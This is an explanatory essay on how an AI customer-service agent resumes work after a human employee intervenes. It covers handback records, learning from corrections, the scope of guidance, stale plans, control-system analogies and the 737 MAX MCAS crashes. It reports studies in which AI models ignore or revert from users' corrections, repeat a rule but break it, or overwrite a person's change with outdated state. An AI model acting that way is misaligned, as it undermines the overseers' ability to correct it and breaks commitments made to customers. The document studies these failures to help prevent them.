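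The overall loss was 19% in the real coding sessions, but the summaries in *Lost in Context Compaction* lost 83% of the instructions that researchers had planted. The higher figure comes mostly from openly available models, several of them small, and from instructions placed in about 100,000 tokens of other material. With 10,000 tokens, the summaries kept about 90% of the instructions in one dataset. An operator with short chats and a strong model should expect a loss below 83%.

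A separate list of instructions works much better than a summary alone. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction into a list, which the software then attached to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions. On test questions with two possible answers, the models chose the one that obeyed the instruction 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% with the summary alone. But the small model reads only user messages, so it would miss an instruction that Dana left in a system message. The operator would have to give the small model employees' messages too, or give employees a separate field for guidance and copy its contents unchanged into every summary.

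### What the handback record should contain

Besides the state of the work, which the draft protocol by Shahid and colleagues already covers, the agent needs to know what the user has heard from the intervener. Filled in for Maya's case, a record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intervener | Dana, customer service employee, may waive fees |
| Time | Joined at 14:02, left at 14:07 |
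| Reason | Maya objected to the delivery fee, which the agent may not waive |
| Said to Maya | "I am waiving the 30 euro delivery fee as an exception. Your washing machine will arrive on Thursday before noon." |
| Commitments | Fee waiver: done. Thursday delivery: promised, not yet booked |
| Changes outside the chat | Dana took 30 euros off the bill at 14:06 |
| Guidance, not visible to Maya | Offer no vouchers |
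| Next step | Dana books the slot. The agent tells Maya when the carrier confirms it |
| Missing or withheld | None |

The software can automatically fill in the times, the messages and the change to the bill. Dana has to add her reason, her guidance, and who does what next, which should take a minute at most. The record should at least preserve the exact wording of her guidance, though how long it applies is a separate question.

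The record should quote what Dana told Maya, because a summary could easily reduce it to "fee waived, delivery Thursday" and lose "as an exception" and "before noon". The model should also receive the record directly, rather than a pointer to a file. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history in a file and telling the agent where to find it. This did not improve results compared with an ordinary summary, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They measured task success, not obedience to instructions, but the result gives no reason to expect that an agent will look up what Dana said if the record only points to a file.

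An empty entry is ambiguous, because it could mean that nothing happened or that nobody wrote it down. The software should therefore enter "none" or "unknown". If an entry is unknown, the agent should check the systems it has access to and then tell Maya what it still doesn't know. Suppose Dana had spoken to her by phone and the record showed only that the call took place:

> Dana spoke with you on the phone, but I don't have a record of what you agreed about the delivery. I can see that the 30 euro delivery fee is off your bill. The carrier has no delivery time for you yet. What did Dana tell you about the delivery time? I'll check with her before I confirm one.

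This reply doesn't suggest that Dana promised nothing, and it doesn't invent a delivery date. But it makes Maya repeat something, so the agent should ask Dana instead if she can answer within a minute or two. If the software withheld something for privacy, the agent should not ask Maya to repeat it. For example, it can ask whether the payment went through without asking for the card number.

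## What does an intervention tell the agent about what is wanted?

A complete record shows the agent what Dana did, but the agent still has to work out what her intervention means for what it does next. The intervention may have been a disturbance, after which the agent should resume its old plan. Herrmann's driver, who halts automatic parking for a group of children, has no complaint about how the car parks, so the car should go on as before. The intervention may also be evidence that the plan, or the aim behind it, was wrong. If Dana waived the fee because the agent had misread the shop's policy, resuming the old plan will repeat the mistake with the next customer.

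Users rarely say whether they are intervening to correct the agent. In CowCorpus, some users stepped in because the agent had gone against a preference, and others to solve a captcha, which reveals nothing about their aims. Son and colleagues' study of design agents gives a rough idea of how common different reasons are. In 255 requests, designers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (11%) or because its work was poor (15%). They also stepped in because they had thought of a new task (15%), wanted to see a result sooner (15%), wanted to do the fine detail themselves (10%) or had a new idea while watching (4%). An agent that took every intervention as criticism would often have been wrong.

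### A robot that learns from a push

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug to a table. The arm holds the mug so high that a fall would break it, so a person pushes the arm down. Under impedance control, a common method, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its original path as soon as she lets go, so she has to keep pushing until the mug is on the table. Bajcsy and colleagues argue that she pushed because the robot's objective was wrong, and that the robot should revise the objective and carry the mug lower for the rest of the way. Letting go of the arm is only loosely comparable to handing a conversation back to an agent, but the agent has the same choice between resuming its original plan and revising its objective.

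Their model describes what the person wants as a reward:

*r* = *θ* · *φ*(*x*, *u*, *h*) − *λ*‖*h*‖².

Here *x* is the arm's position and velocity, *u* is the force from its motors, and *h* is the force of the person's push. The features *φ* are scores for aspects of the task, such as how low and how upright the arm holds the mug. The weights *θ* measure how much each feature matters, and the dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. The last term subtracts the person's effort, and *λ* sets how much that effort counts. The person knows *θ*, while the robot has only an estimate of it.

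A push affects only one moment of the movement. The robot therefore bends its planned path *R* smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result, *C*, as the path the person wants. The model assumes that people aren't perfect, but tend to choose paths that score well by their own weights and don't depart from the plan more than necessary:

Pr(*C*) ∝ exp(*θ* · *Φ*(*C*) − *λ*‖*C* − *R*‖²),

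where *Φ* adds up each feature's score over the whole path. Bajcsy and colleagues then look for the weights that best explain the push without moving too far from the earlier estimate. After some approximations, this gives a short update rule:

*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) + *α* × (*Φ*(*C*) − *Φ*(*R*)).

The constant *α* sets how strongly one correction changes the weights. Suppose the planned path scores 4 for staying low and 9 for keeping the mug upright. The corrected path scores 7 and 8, because the push also tilted the mug a little. With *α* = 0.1, the weight for staying low rises by 0.3 and the weight for keeping the mug upright falls by 0.1. The robot plans a new path with these weights and stays lower after the person lets go.

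Ten people tested the method on a real arm with three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it close to the table, and not carrying it over a laptop. The arm started each task with the wrong objective. When it learned from their pushes, participants used less force (F(1,116) = 86.3) and pushed for less time (F = 75.5), and the arm came closer to the desired movement (F = 21.9). F compares the variation between the two methods with the unexplained variation, and would be around 1 if the method made no difference. All three results had p < 0.0001. Participants also rated both arms on a seven-point scale, on which higher is better:

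| Rating | Arm that returned to its path | Arm that learned |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The last difference was not significant. One participant said that after a hard push the arm seemed to "fall into another mode", so people may find a machine that revises its aims more helpful but no easier to predict.

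The researchers showed participants the desired movement and asked them to get the robot to make it, so every push was a deliberate correction. The study shows how much a robot gains by learning from pushes that are corrections rather than disturbances, but it doesn't test whether a robot can tell the two apart. It also doesn't establish when a robot should carry a learned objective over to the next task.

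The robot could also go halfway, keeping the bent path without updating its weights. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) found in a simulation that such a robot needed more corrections than one that updated its weights, because it never learned what the person wanted. A customer-service agent would make a similar error if it left the fee out of its next reply but included it again when Maya asked for the total.

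### Corrections that change more than the person meant

In the mug example, the person accidentally tilted the mug, and the robot put less weight on keeping it upright. To prevent this, Losey and colleagues had the robot update only the weight of the feature that the correction changed most. The correction changed the score for staying low by 3 points and the score for keeping upright by 1, so the robot would raise the first weight by 0.3 and leave the second alone. They simulated a person who tends to pull the cup towards herself while pushing it down. She had to correct the robot in 5.24 time steps on average when it updated all the weights, and in 3.56 when it updated one at a time.

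A test with twelve people gave mixed results. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the robot ended with more accurate weights if it updated one weight at a time. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the angle weight, but the robot learned the height weight less accurately. In both tasks, the method led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, but participants didn't push the robot significantly less.

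An employee's message also includes details she doesn't mean to teach. Dana's waiver is short, has no greeting and names a weekday. An agent that imitated all of this would copy her typing habits along with her decision. The one-at-a-time rule suggests that the agent look for the largest difference between what it planned and what Dana did, which is the fee.

The rule can mislead when someone makes several corrections to the same task. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that such corrections are connected, and that a robot loses information if it treats them as independent. Dana waived the fee and then asked the agent not to offer vouchers. Together, but not separately, these actions suggest that she regards the waiver as Maya's whole compensation for the delay.

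### Corrections that fit no known aim

Sometimes the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. Suppose she pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot doesn't represent its distance from people. If the push also lowers the arm slightly, the robot will conclude that she wants the mug closer to the table. With the usual methods, the robot picks the best explanation it has, even if none is any good.

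Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, made the robot learn less from such pushes. The robot calculates *g*, the gentlest push that would have caused the same change in the features it knows, and compares it with the actual push *h*:

*β* = *k* / (2 × (‖*h*‖² − ‖*g*‖²)),

where *k* is the number of dimensions of the push, such as seven for an arm with seven joints. If the squared forces are 10 and 9, *β* is 3.5. The person pushed almost straight down and probably wanted the arm lower. If they are 10 and 3, *β* is 0.5. She wasted most of her effort if lowering the arm was her aim, so she probably wanted something else.

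Using sample pushes whose purpose they knew, Bobu and colleagues estimated which values of *β* are typical of corrections that the robot can and cannot understand. From this the robot calculates *w*, the probability that the correction concerns a feature it knows. In the notation used above, the update becomes

*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) + *w* × *α* × (*Φ*(*C*) − *Φ*(*R*)).

With *w* = 1 this is the earlier rule, and with *w* = 0 the robot learns nothing. Learning less protects what the robot already had right, but it doesn't show the robot what the person wanted. In a study with twelve people, the cautious robot stayed closer to the desired movement when participants corrected something it had no feature for (p = 0.001), but caution made no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't think the robot understood them better or did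 the task better.

Without a physical push to measure, a conversational agent can still check whether its explanation fits more than one decision. If Dana waives the fee for Maya and an hour later charges it to another customer with the same delay, the delay alone doesn't explain her decisions. She may be considering something the agent can't see, such as earlier complaints. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues warn in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) that the more aims a robot can represent, the more easily one of them will fit a correction by chance. The robot may then need many more corrections before it notices that no aim fits them all. This problem is probably worse for a language model, which can produce a plausible reason for almost any single decision.

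### Was Dana's waiver an exception?

The same kind of reasoning applies to Dana's message. Let A be the hypothesis that she made a one-off exception, and B the hypothesis that the agent had misread the policy, which in fact allows a refund when a delivery is late. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Suppose also that Dana would write "as an exception" with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. Bayes' rule then gives

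P(A) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.56 / 0.59 ≈ 0.95.

If Dana had written only "I am waiving the fee", the probability would shift from 0.7 in favour of B, because she would have left out the phrase with probability 0.2 under A and 0.9 under B. The size of the shift depends on how often employees explain themselves.

| What the agent has | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of A |
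|---|---|---|---|
| A waiver "as an exception" | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.95 |
| A waiver without a reason | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.34 |
| The same, from staff who seldom give reasons | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.63 |
| Only the lower bill, because Dana's message is missing | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 |

In the third row, Dana is assumed to write the phrase with probability 0.3 under A and 0.05 under B. In the last row, the agent can't tell what she wrote, so it learns nothing from the missing phrase. An agent that mistakes a missing message for an unexplained waiver would give A a probability of 0.34 instead of 0.70.

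These probabilities are invented, and a language model wouldn't normally do this calculation before replying. But an operator could go through old chats and count how often employees say so when they make an exception. If they rarely do, it would help if the handback record had a field for choosing between "exception" and "the agent was wrong".

For the rest of Maya's chat, the agent doesn't need to choose between A and B, because she doesn't owe the fee under either. The choice starts to matter when another customer with a late delivery asks for the same refund.

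### How far does guidance reach?

An instruction can apply to one message, one conversation, one user or all users. The person intervening often doesn't say which, because it seems obvious to her at the time.

| Scope | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Dana: "Don't answer her last question yet, I'm calling the carrier." | The carrier's answer |
| This conversation | Dana: "Offer no vouchers." | The end of the case, or a change in the facts behind it |
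| This user | Maya asks for short replies. | Maya changes her mind |
| All users | Dana corrects the agent's statement that the shop delivers on Sundays. | A new delivery schedule |

The waiver fits none of these exactly. It applies to one order, so it must outlast the conversation. If Maya opens a new chat next week to ask about her bill, she still doesn't owe the 30 euros. But if she orders a dryer, the usual delivery fee applies. If Maya isn't home on Thursday and the carrier charges another 30 euros for a second delivery attempt, it's unclear whether the waiver covers that, since Dana granted it because the shop was late.

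The voucher note has at least two plausible meanings. Dana may think that Maya has had enough compensation, or the shop may have stopped giving vouchers to anyone. Both lead to the same behaviour in the current conversation, so the agent can comply without asking which she meant. It should not use the note to refuse vouchers to other customers, because the operator's general instructions already cover those customers. If the washing machine fails to arrive on Thursday and Maya asks for a voucher, the agent should ask Dana again. Dana wrote the note expecting the delivery to arrive, so she may no longer think that Maya has had enough compensation.

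Even applying guidance only to "this conversation" can be too broad. In its report on the agent model *Apodex 1.1*, the AI developer Apodex (2026) treats a user's message about priorities or method as part of the current task, but one that materially changes the requested outcome as the start of a new task. If Maya stops asking about the delay and wants advice on buying a dryer, she has started a new task in the same chat, and guidance about compensation for the delay has no clear bearing on it.

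### When to ask

The agent should ask about scope when the plausible readings call for different actions and a wrong guess would cost more than the question. If *p* is the probability that its best guess is wrong, *c* the cost of that error and *a* the cost of asking, it should ask when

*p* × *c* > *a*.

Suppose another customer, Tom, has a late delivery and wants his fee back. Wrongly refusing him costs the shop only 5 euros in goodwill and staff time, because it can still refund him later. Wrongly waiving the fee costs 30 euros, and asking Dana costs 50 cents of her time. If Dana called Maya's waiver an exception, refusing Tom has a 0.05 probability of being wrong. The expected cost is 25 cents, less than the cost of asking, so the agent can refuse without asking. If she gave no reason, refusing costs 0.66 × 5 = 3.30 euros on average and waiving costs 0.34 × 30 = 10.20 euros, so the agent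 should ask.

The agent should ask even if it is fairly sure of B, unless the operator has authorized it to waive fees. Evidence that it misread a rule is a good reason to have somebody check the rule, but it doesn't give the agent more authority. The agent should ask Dana or her team, because Maya can't know the policy for other customers. The question should include the likely answers: "You waived the delivery fee for a late order today. Was that only for this customer, or should I offer it whenever we deliver late?" Dana can answer in one word, and her answer will also apply to customers after Tom.

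If nobody is available, it is usually safer for the agent to apply the correction only to the case in which the person made it and keep the old rule for other customers. Corrected facts are the main exception. If Dana says the shop doesn't deliver on Sundays, the agent should stop promising Sunday deliveries to anyone until somebody has checked. She could be mistaken, and *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) treats a correction as a hypothesis until evidence settles it, but pausing a doubtful promise does little harm.

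### Learning too little

An agent that repeats a fault someone has already corrected has learned too little from the correction, and forgetting is only part of the reason. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 142 cases from one user's work with coding agents in which the agent had violated a correction. They turned some of these into 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent cleans up temporary files, and tested six models on them.

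Without any record of the user's corrections, the models met 31.6% of the applicable preferences. With Mem0, a memory system that searches for relevant past corrections, they met 42.5%. With a written list of all the user's rules, they met only 55.0%, and cutting the list down to the relevant rules didn't help. The models sometimes repeated a rule in their plan but didn't follow it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task. Compliance rose to 70.1% when each rule included where it applied and how to check it, and a checker applied these criteria to the agent's work.

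Zhou and colleagues then built a system that automatically turns corrections into such rules. It extracts the requested behaviour and its scope, conditions and exceptions. In a separate test with simulated users, they compared giving selected rules as text with giving the same rules and adding checks during the work. On ClawArena, one of their two benchmarks, the checks cut the share of answers that violated a preference from 55.5% to 39.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 84.7% to 68.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On the other, a travel-planning benchmark, the checks improved results by at most 2.7 points.

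For Maya's chat, this suggests that the software should do more than include "offer no vouchers" in the transcript. A second model could check each draft reply before it is sent and return it for revision if it offers a voucher. The waiver would need a similar check to catch any sentence that treats the 30 euros as still owed.

Corrections can also help an agent in later conversations. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this with 97 simulated bank-service tasks. After each failed conversation, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote one "when this happens, do that" rule for its memory. Across four attempts at each task, Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often with these corrections as it did without the memory. When it learned only whether it had succeeded, it did so 1.6 times as often as without the memory. With corrections, Claude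 Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. The agent faced the same tasks again with perfectly reliable feedback, so the gains show that it can reuse a correction when the same case recurs, which is easier than judging whether Maya's case resembles Tom's. The agent could save rules only after a conversation had ended, so that a confident mistake halfway through wouldn't enter its memory. Maya's agent should likewise wait until her case is closed before it proposes any rule for other customers, though it should honour the waiver at once.

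### Learning too much

An agent learns too much from a correction when it applies that correction to cases it wasn't meant to cover. If Maya's agent concluded that it should waive the fee for every late delivery, and the shop had 200 of them a month, the mistake would cost up to 6,000 euros a month. It could also go unnoticed for longer than a wrong refusal, because customers seldom complain about refunds they weren't owed. Tests can miss this kind of mistake too. For example, Zhou and colleagues' violation rate counts applicable preferences that the agent ignored, so it doesn't directly measure how often the agent applied a rule to the wrong task.

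*RLVF* (2024) found that models trained on verbal feedback meant for only some situations also followed it elsewhere. Its training method greatly reduced this, and the models followed the feedback only slightly less where it did apply. These errors can also build up over repeated corrections. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), robots received a series of spoken or written corrections from real people. The older methods got worse as they accumulated features irrelevant to what the person wanted, while the new method, which edits the set of features, kept its performance.

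An operator can limit the damage by treating the current case and future cases separately. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a system that writes notes during customer-service conversations and lets employees edit them. An edit applies immediately to the current conversation. Before the edits are used to train the model, another model checks them and people review a sample, because some edits reflect an employee's personal preference or the needs of one case. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that the people whose edits train a model may want different things from those who use it later. For example, if Dana is more generous than her colleagues, a model trained on her chats will be too.

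By default, Zhou and colleagues' system keeps rules inactive when their scope is unclear, so the agent neither sees them nor has to follow them. It also doesn't store instructions meant for a single task as lasting rules. The shop could likewise keep a possible rule about late deliveries inactive until someone responsible for the refund policy approves it. Maya keeps her waiver in the meantime, because it depends on Dana's promise, not on the rule.

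## How can the agent continue the task without undoing what the person did?

When Dana took over, the agent probably had a plan for the rest of the chat. It had just refused the refund, so it might have gone on to explain the fee rule, ask the carrier about the delay and offer Maya a voucher. What Dana did over the next five minutes made most of that plan wrong. A plan is stale when the agent made it for a situation that someone has since changed.

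The agent can undo Dana's work by following a plan it made before she stepped in, even if it understands what she did. Suppose the agent read Maya's bill at 14:01, when she owed 499 euros for the washing machine and 30 for delivery, and prepared an update to add her new phone number. At 14:06 Dana removed the delivery fee. If the agent's update now saves the whole bill as the agent last read it, plus the phone number, it will accidentally restore the old total of 529 euros, and Maya will owe the delivery fee again.

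The standard way to prevent this in databases is a version check. The agent sends its update with the version number of the bill it read, and the billing system refuses the update if the bill has changed since. The agent then has to read the bill again before it can add the phone number. The version check doesn't cover messages to Maya, so the agent also has to update its plan to avoid sending her outdated information.

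### What a controller does while a person is in charge

Engineers who automate industrial plants have an exact solution to a simpler form of this problem. Take a controller that keeps a tank at a target temperature by opening and closing a steam valve. Its output *u* is how far the valve is open, in percent. A proportional-integral controller, a very common type, calculates

*u*(*t*) = *K*ₚ × *e*(*t*) + *I*(*t*), where *I*(*t*) = *K*ᵢ × ∫ *e*(*t*) d*t*.

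The error *e* is the target temperature minus the measured one, and *K*ₚ and *K*ᵢ are constants. The first, proportional term responds to the present error. The second, integral term adds up past errors, so it stores roughly how far open the valve has to be to hold the target.

Now an operator switches the controller to manual mode, sets the valve to 60 and later switches back to automatic. When she does, the proportional term is 5 and the stored integral is still 40, its value from before she stepped in. The controller adds the two and moves the valve to 45. Nothing in the tank has changed, but the valve closes by 15 points because the controller resumed from its old state.

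Engineers call that jump a bump, and the method that prevents it bumpless transfer. While the operator is in charge, the controller keeps adjusting its integral so that its own formula would give her output:

*I* = *u*(operator) − *K*ₚ × *e* = 60 − 5 = 55.

When she hands back control, the formula gives 5 + 55 = 60 and the valve stays where she left it.

| State of the controller at the return | Proportional term | Integral | Output |
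|---|---|---|---|
| Integral frozen since the operator stepped in | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Integral kept adding up the error for a minute | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Integral tracked the operator's output | 5 | 55 | 60 |

The middle row assumes that the error adds 0.5 to the integral every second, or 30 in a minute. A controller that keeps calculating in the background without tracking the operator can therefore do as badly as one that pauses. The same applies to an agent that keeps planning while Dana talks to Maya but never takes Dana's messages into account.

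Tracking sets only the starting point. If the tank is still too cold, the integral keeps growing from 55 and the valve opens further than the operator had set it, because the target hasn't changed. Some controllers can also make the target follow the measured temperature during manual operation, so that they then hold whatever temperature the operator reached. The engineer has to choose between these based on whether the operator wanted a different valve position for the same target or a different target. The robot arm that learned from a push could similarly either resume its objective or revise it.

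For Maya's agent, tracking would mean sending nothing while Dana is in charge, but updating its working notes to show that the fee is gone, the bill is 499 euros and Dana has promised Thursday. Its notes would then be current at the handback, so it would have no old position to return to.

The comparison fails in two ways. The controller has to match only one number, which it can measure, while Dana left a decision, a promise and a private instruction, some of which may be missing from the record. The controller can also match the operator's output by changing its integral term, whatever her reason for choosing 60. But if an agent adjusted itself until it would have waived the fee unprompted, it would start waiving fees for other customers.

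The valve and the agent also differ in whether gradual change is acceptable. A valve that drifts from 60 to 65 as the tank needs more heat is working properly. An agent that honours the waiver in its first reply but drifts back to the fee rule by its fifth has broken Dana's promise, just as if it had ignored the waiver from the start. A fluent, polite reply can still charge Maya 30 euros, so a smooth return is easy to mistake for a correct one.

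### A system that kept starting again

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX did the opposite of tracking. When a sensor showed too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust the stabilizer to "trim" the aircraft so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the controls.

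On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, the left sensor showed an angle about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS relied on the left one. The pilots could stop or reverse MCAS's trim movements with switches on the control wheel. Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) explains in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that using the switches also reset the system. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. The designers had assumed that pilots would use the switches to restore the trim completely, so each new movement would start from neutral.

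*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, reports more than 20 of these movements in the last six minutes. The crew countered every one, but the last few only partly. The captain asked the first officer to take the controls at 23:30:48 UTC, and KNKT gives the sequence that followed. Lower trim values mean the stabilizer pushes the nose further down.

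| Time (UTC) | Trim command | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 23:30:49 | First officer, nose up, 3 seconds | 5.4 |
| 23:31:00 | MCAS, nose down, 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:08 | First officer, nose up, 1 second | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS, nose down, about 3 seconds, then first officer, nose up, 1 second | 2.9 |
| 23:31:19 | First officer, nose up, 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS, nose down, 8 seconds | 1.3 |
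| 23:31:36 | First officer, nose up, 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | MCAS, nose down, 4 seconds | 0.3 |

The first officer trimmed up for two more seconds, MCAS started again at 23:31:53, and the flight data recording ended a second later. All 189 people on board died. In this last minute, MCAS trimmed down for about 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed up for 10, so each movement began from a worse position than the one before.

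The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on March 10, 2019, killed 157 people. According to preliminary findings summarised by the NTSB, the captain partly countered the first nose-down movement, and the next one began about five seconds after he stopped. The crew then seems to have cut the power to the trim motor. About 32 seconds before impact, the motor apparently had power again. The pilots briefly trimmed the nose up twice, and five seconds later the automatic trim pushed it down for the last time.

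MCAS reset when the pilots' input ended. It kept no record that they had just reversed its action, and the reading that had triggered it was still present. The day before, a different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft. Their captain cut the power to the trim motor, but when he restored it, handing control back to the system, the problem returned almost immediately. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

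Customer service software can contain the same loop. For example, a nightly program might compare every bill with the price list and add any missing delivery fee. If Dana removes Maya's fee in the afternoon, the program restores it at midnight, and Dana removes it again the next day. The program has nowhere to record that a person removed the fee on purpose, so it treats each correction as a billing error.

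Boeing changed the system after the crashes. According to the aviation news site Air101 (2019), Dan Elwell, deputy head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress that MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it could operate only once unless the problem had been "completely resolved". The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) found the redesign compliant and safe.

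Both restrictions would suit an agent. After a person reverses one of its actions, the agent shouldn't repeat that action unless it has new evidence, and the passing of time isn't new evidence. When two sources disagree, such as a price list with a delivery fee and a bill without one, it should find out why before it changes either. The agent has an advantage over MCAS because Dana's message gives the reason for the difference.

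### When a model doubts the update

A language model can continue with its old plan even after it has been given new information. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* by changing problems while reasoning models were solving them. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

The researchers measured the length of a model's reasoning on a problem. They then cut the reasoning off at points between 10% and 90% of that length, inserted a correction and let the model continue. In one programming problem, the original text gave the range of a jury's scores as 0 to *y*, and the correction changed it to 1 to *y*. Without the corrections, accuracy was close to zero, which makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers.

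The problems ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and programming. The three main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, all of which anyone can download. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late in the reasoning.

Wu and colleagues call one cause "self-doubt". The model treats the correction as possibly wrong and goes back to the original version of the problem, even though it was told to expect updates. When corrections were inserted 30% of the way through, about 80% of the errors that followed were of this kind, but the largest losses came with later corrections. Another model classified the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 50. Self-doubt was more common in mathematics than in programming, and GPT-OSS-20B showed little of it.

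Adding a short confirmation after the correction, in the model's own voice, that it had received an update, had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning helped. This removed the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming, though Qwen3 remained fragile on programming tasks. A paraphrase of this confirmation worked about equally well. Correcting course usually took less reasoning than starting over. On programming tasks, GPT-OSS-20B never used more than 110% of its normal amount of reasoning, even when the correction came late.

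Maya's agent could doubt the record of the waiver in the same way, because the record contradicts the agent's own refusal. The operator's software could add one sentence to the record: "The shop's login system confirms that Dana wrote this and that she may waive fees." The software should add it only after the login system has confirmed both facts. All the corrections in the study were true, so the results don't show whether a model would accept a false correction just as readily if it came with a confirmation.

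Telling an agent to hurry can also make it less accurate. When Wu and colleagues told models partway through to answer faster, some stopped reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy on the harder problems fell by up to 30%. If Dana writes "please wrap this up quickly," the agent might skip the lookups that would have shown that its plan was out of date.

It is uncertain how far this applies to conversation, because the study used mathematics and programming problems, with one correction per problem, and mostly small models far behind the best available. Wu and colleagues couldn't interrupt closed models because their interfaces don't allow it. The larger GPT-OSS-120B also showed self-doubt. GPT-5.4-Mini did too, but it was tested through a workaround that the researchers don't regard as a fair test of its normal reasoning.

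The timing of Dana's intervention also matters. If Maya's agent starts to reason only after Dana has left, it reads the waiver before it has any new reasoning to defend. The experiment is closer to Dana stepping in while the agent is halfway through a long job. An operator could adapt the experiment to its own chats by inserting the same waiver after one, two or three refusals and counting how often the agent still treats the fee as owed.

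### Keeping the work that is still valid

An agent that accepts the change still has to decide how much of its earlier work to keep. It will charge Maya the fee if it keeps everything, and ask for her order number again if it keeps nothing.

Apodex trains its agent to separate what an intervention changes from what remains valid. The agent writes its plan on a task board, which the software stores outside the conversation and regularly shows to the model again so that the plan survives compaction. Each entry has an objective, a list of the entries it depends on, the results so far and a status: open, in progress, resolved or cancelled. When a user steps in, the agent changes the entries her message affects, invalidates whatever depended on them, and continues the rest of the work.

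The training examples include corrected facts, new files, changed deadlines, requests to pause and questions about progress. The agent has to treat these differently because a corrected fact may invalidate half the board, while a question about progress needs only a short answer.

On such a board, the agent's plan before Dana joined might have looked like this:

| Planned step | What it depends on | After Dana's intervention |
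|---|---|---|
| Find the order | The order number | Done, keep the result |
| Explain why the fee stays | The rule against refunds | Drop |
| Send Maya a summary of her bill | The total of 529 euros | Redo with the new total |
| Ask the carrier for any free delivery slot | No agreed delivery time | Drop, since Dana is booking Thursday |
| Offer a voucher for the delay | Permission to offer vouchers | Drop |
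| Explain how to prepare for the installation | The model of washing machine | Keep |

The second column is the most important. Without it, the agent might drop its explanation of the fee but still send a summary with the old total, because the summary doesn't look like a step about the fee. The last step is unrelated to Dana's intervention, and Maya still needs it.

Apodex describes how it designed and trained this behaviour. Its benchmark scores for professional work and finance measure the finished product, so they don't show how often the agent classifies an intervention correctly.

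*Reasoning on Call* (Cen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more radical approach with a robot arm that has two controllers. A fast program proposes up to 32 movements at a time, and a slower language-model agent takes over when, for instance, progress stalls. The system suspends the program's commands during a takeover. Before the program resumes, the system discards its leftover movements and has it plan new ones from fresh camera images and the current subtask. The system keeps only the verified results of completed subtasks, so the robot doesn't repeat finished work.

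The robot succeeded in 99.6% of trials on nine simulated tasks, compared with 75.6% for the best rival system in which an agent reviews the robot's actions. The two systems used different language models, and the figures cover the whole design, so they don't measure how much the fresh start contributed. The intervener was also an AI, so it is unclear how well the method handles a person's less predictable changes.

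Whether the agent should sort through its earlier work or discard it depends on how much effort the work would take to redo. A draft reply takes little effort to rewrite, so the agent should throw away any draft it wrote before Dana joined. It should also repeat a quick lookup, such as the total on the bill, whenever she could have changed the result. If the agent had spent two hours comparing repair services for a customer, it would be worth checking which parts of the comparison still hold.

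### Unfinished actions and other people's changes

Some of the agent's actions may still be running when a person takes over. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. They point out that a takeover control works well only if the system also deals with actions that are in progress or just completed. The system could abort them, let the current step finish, or reverse them afterwards. Apodex's software pauses between turns, so a step already under way finishes.

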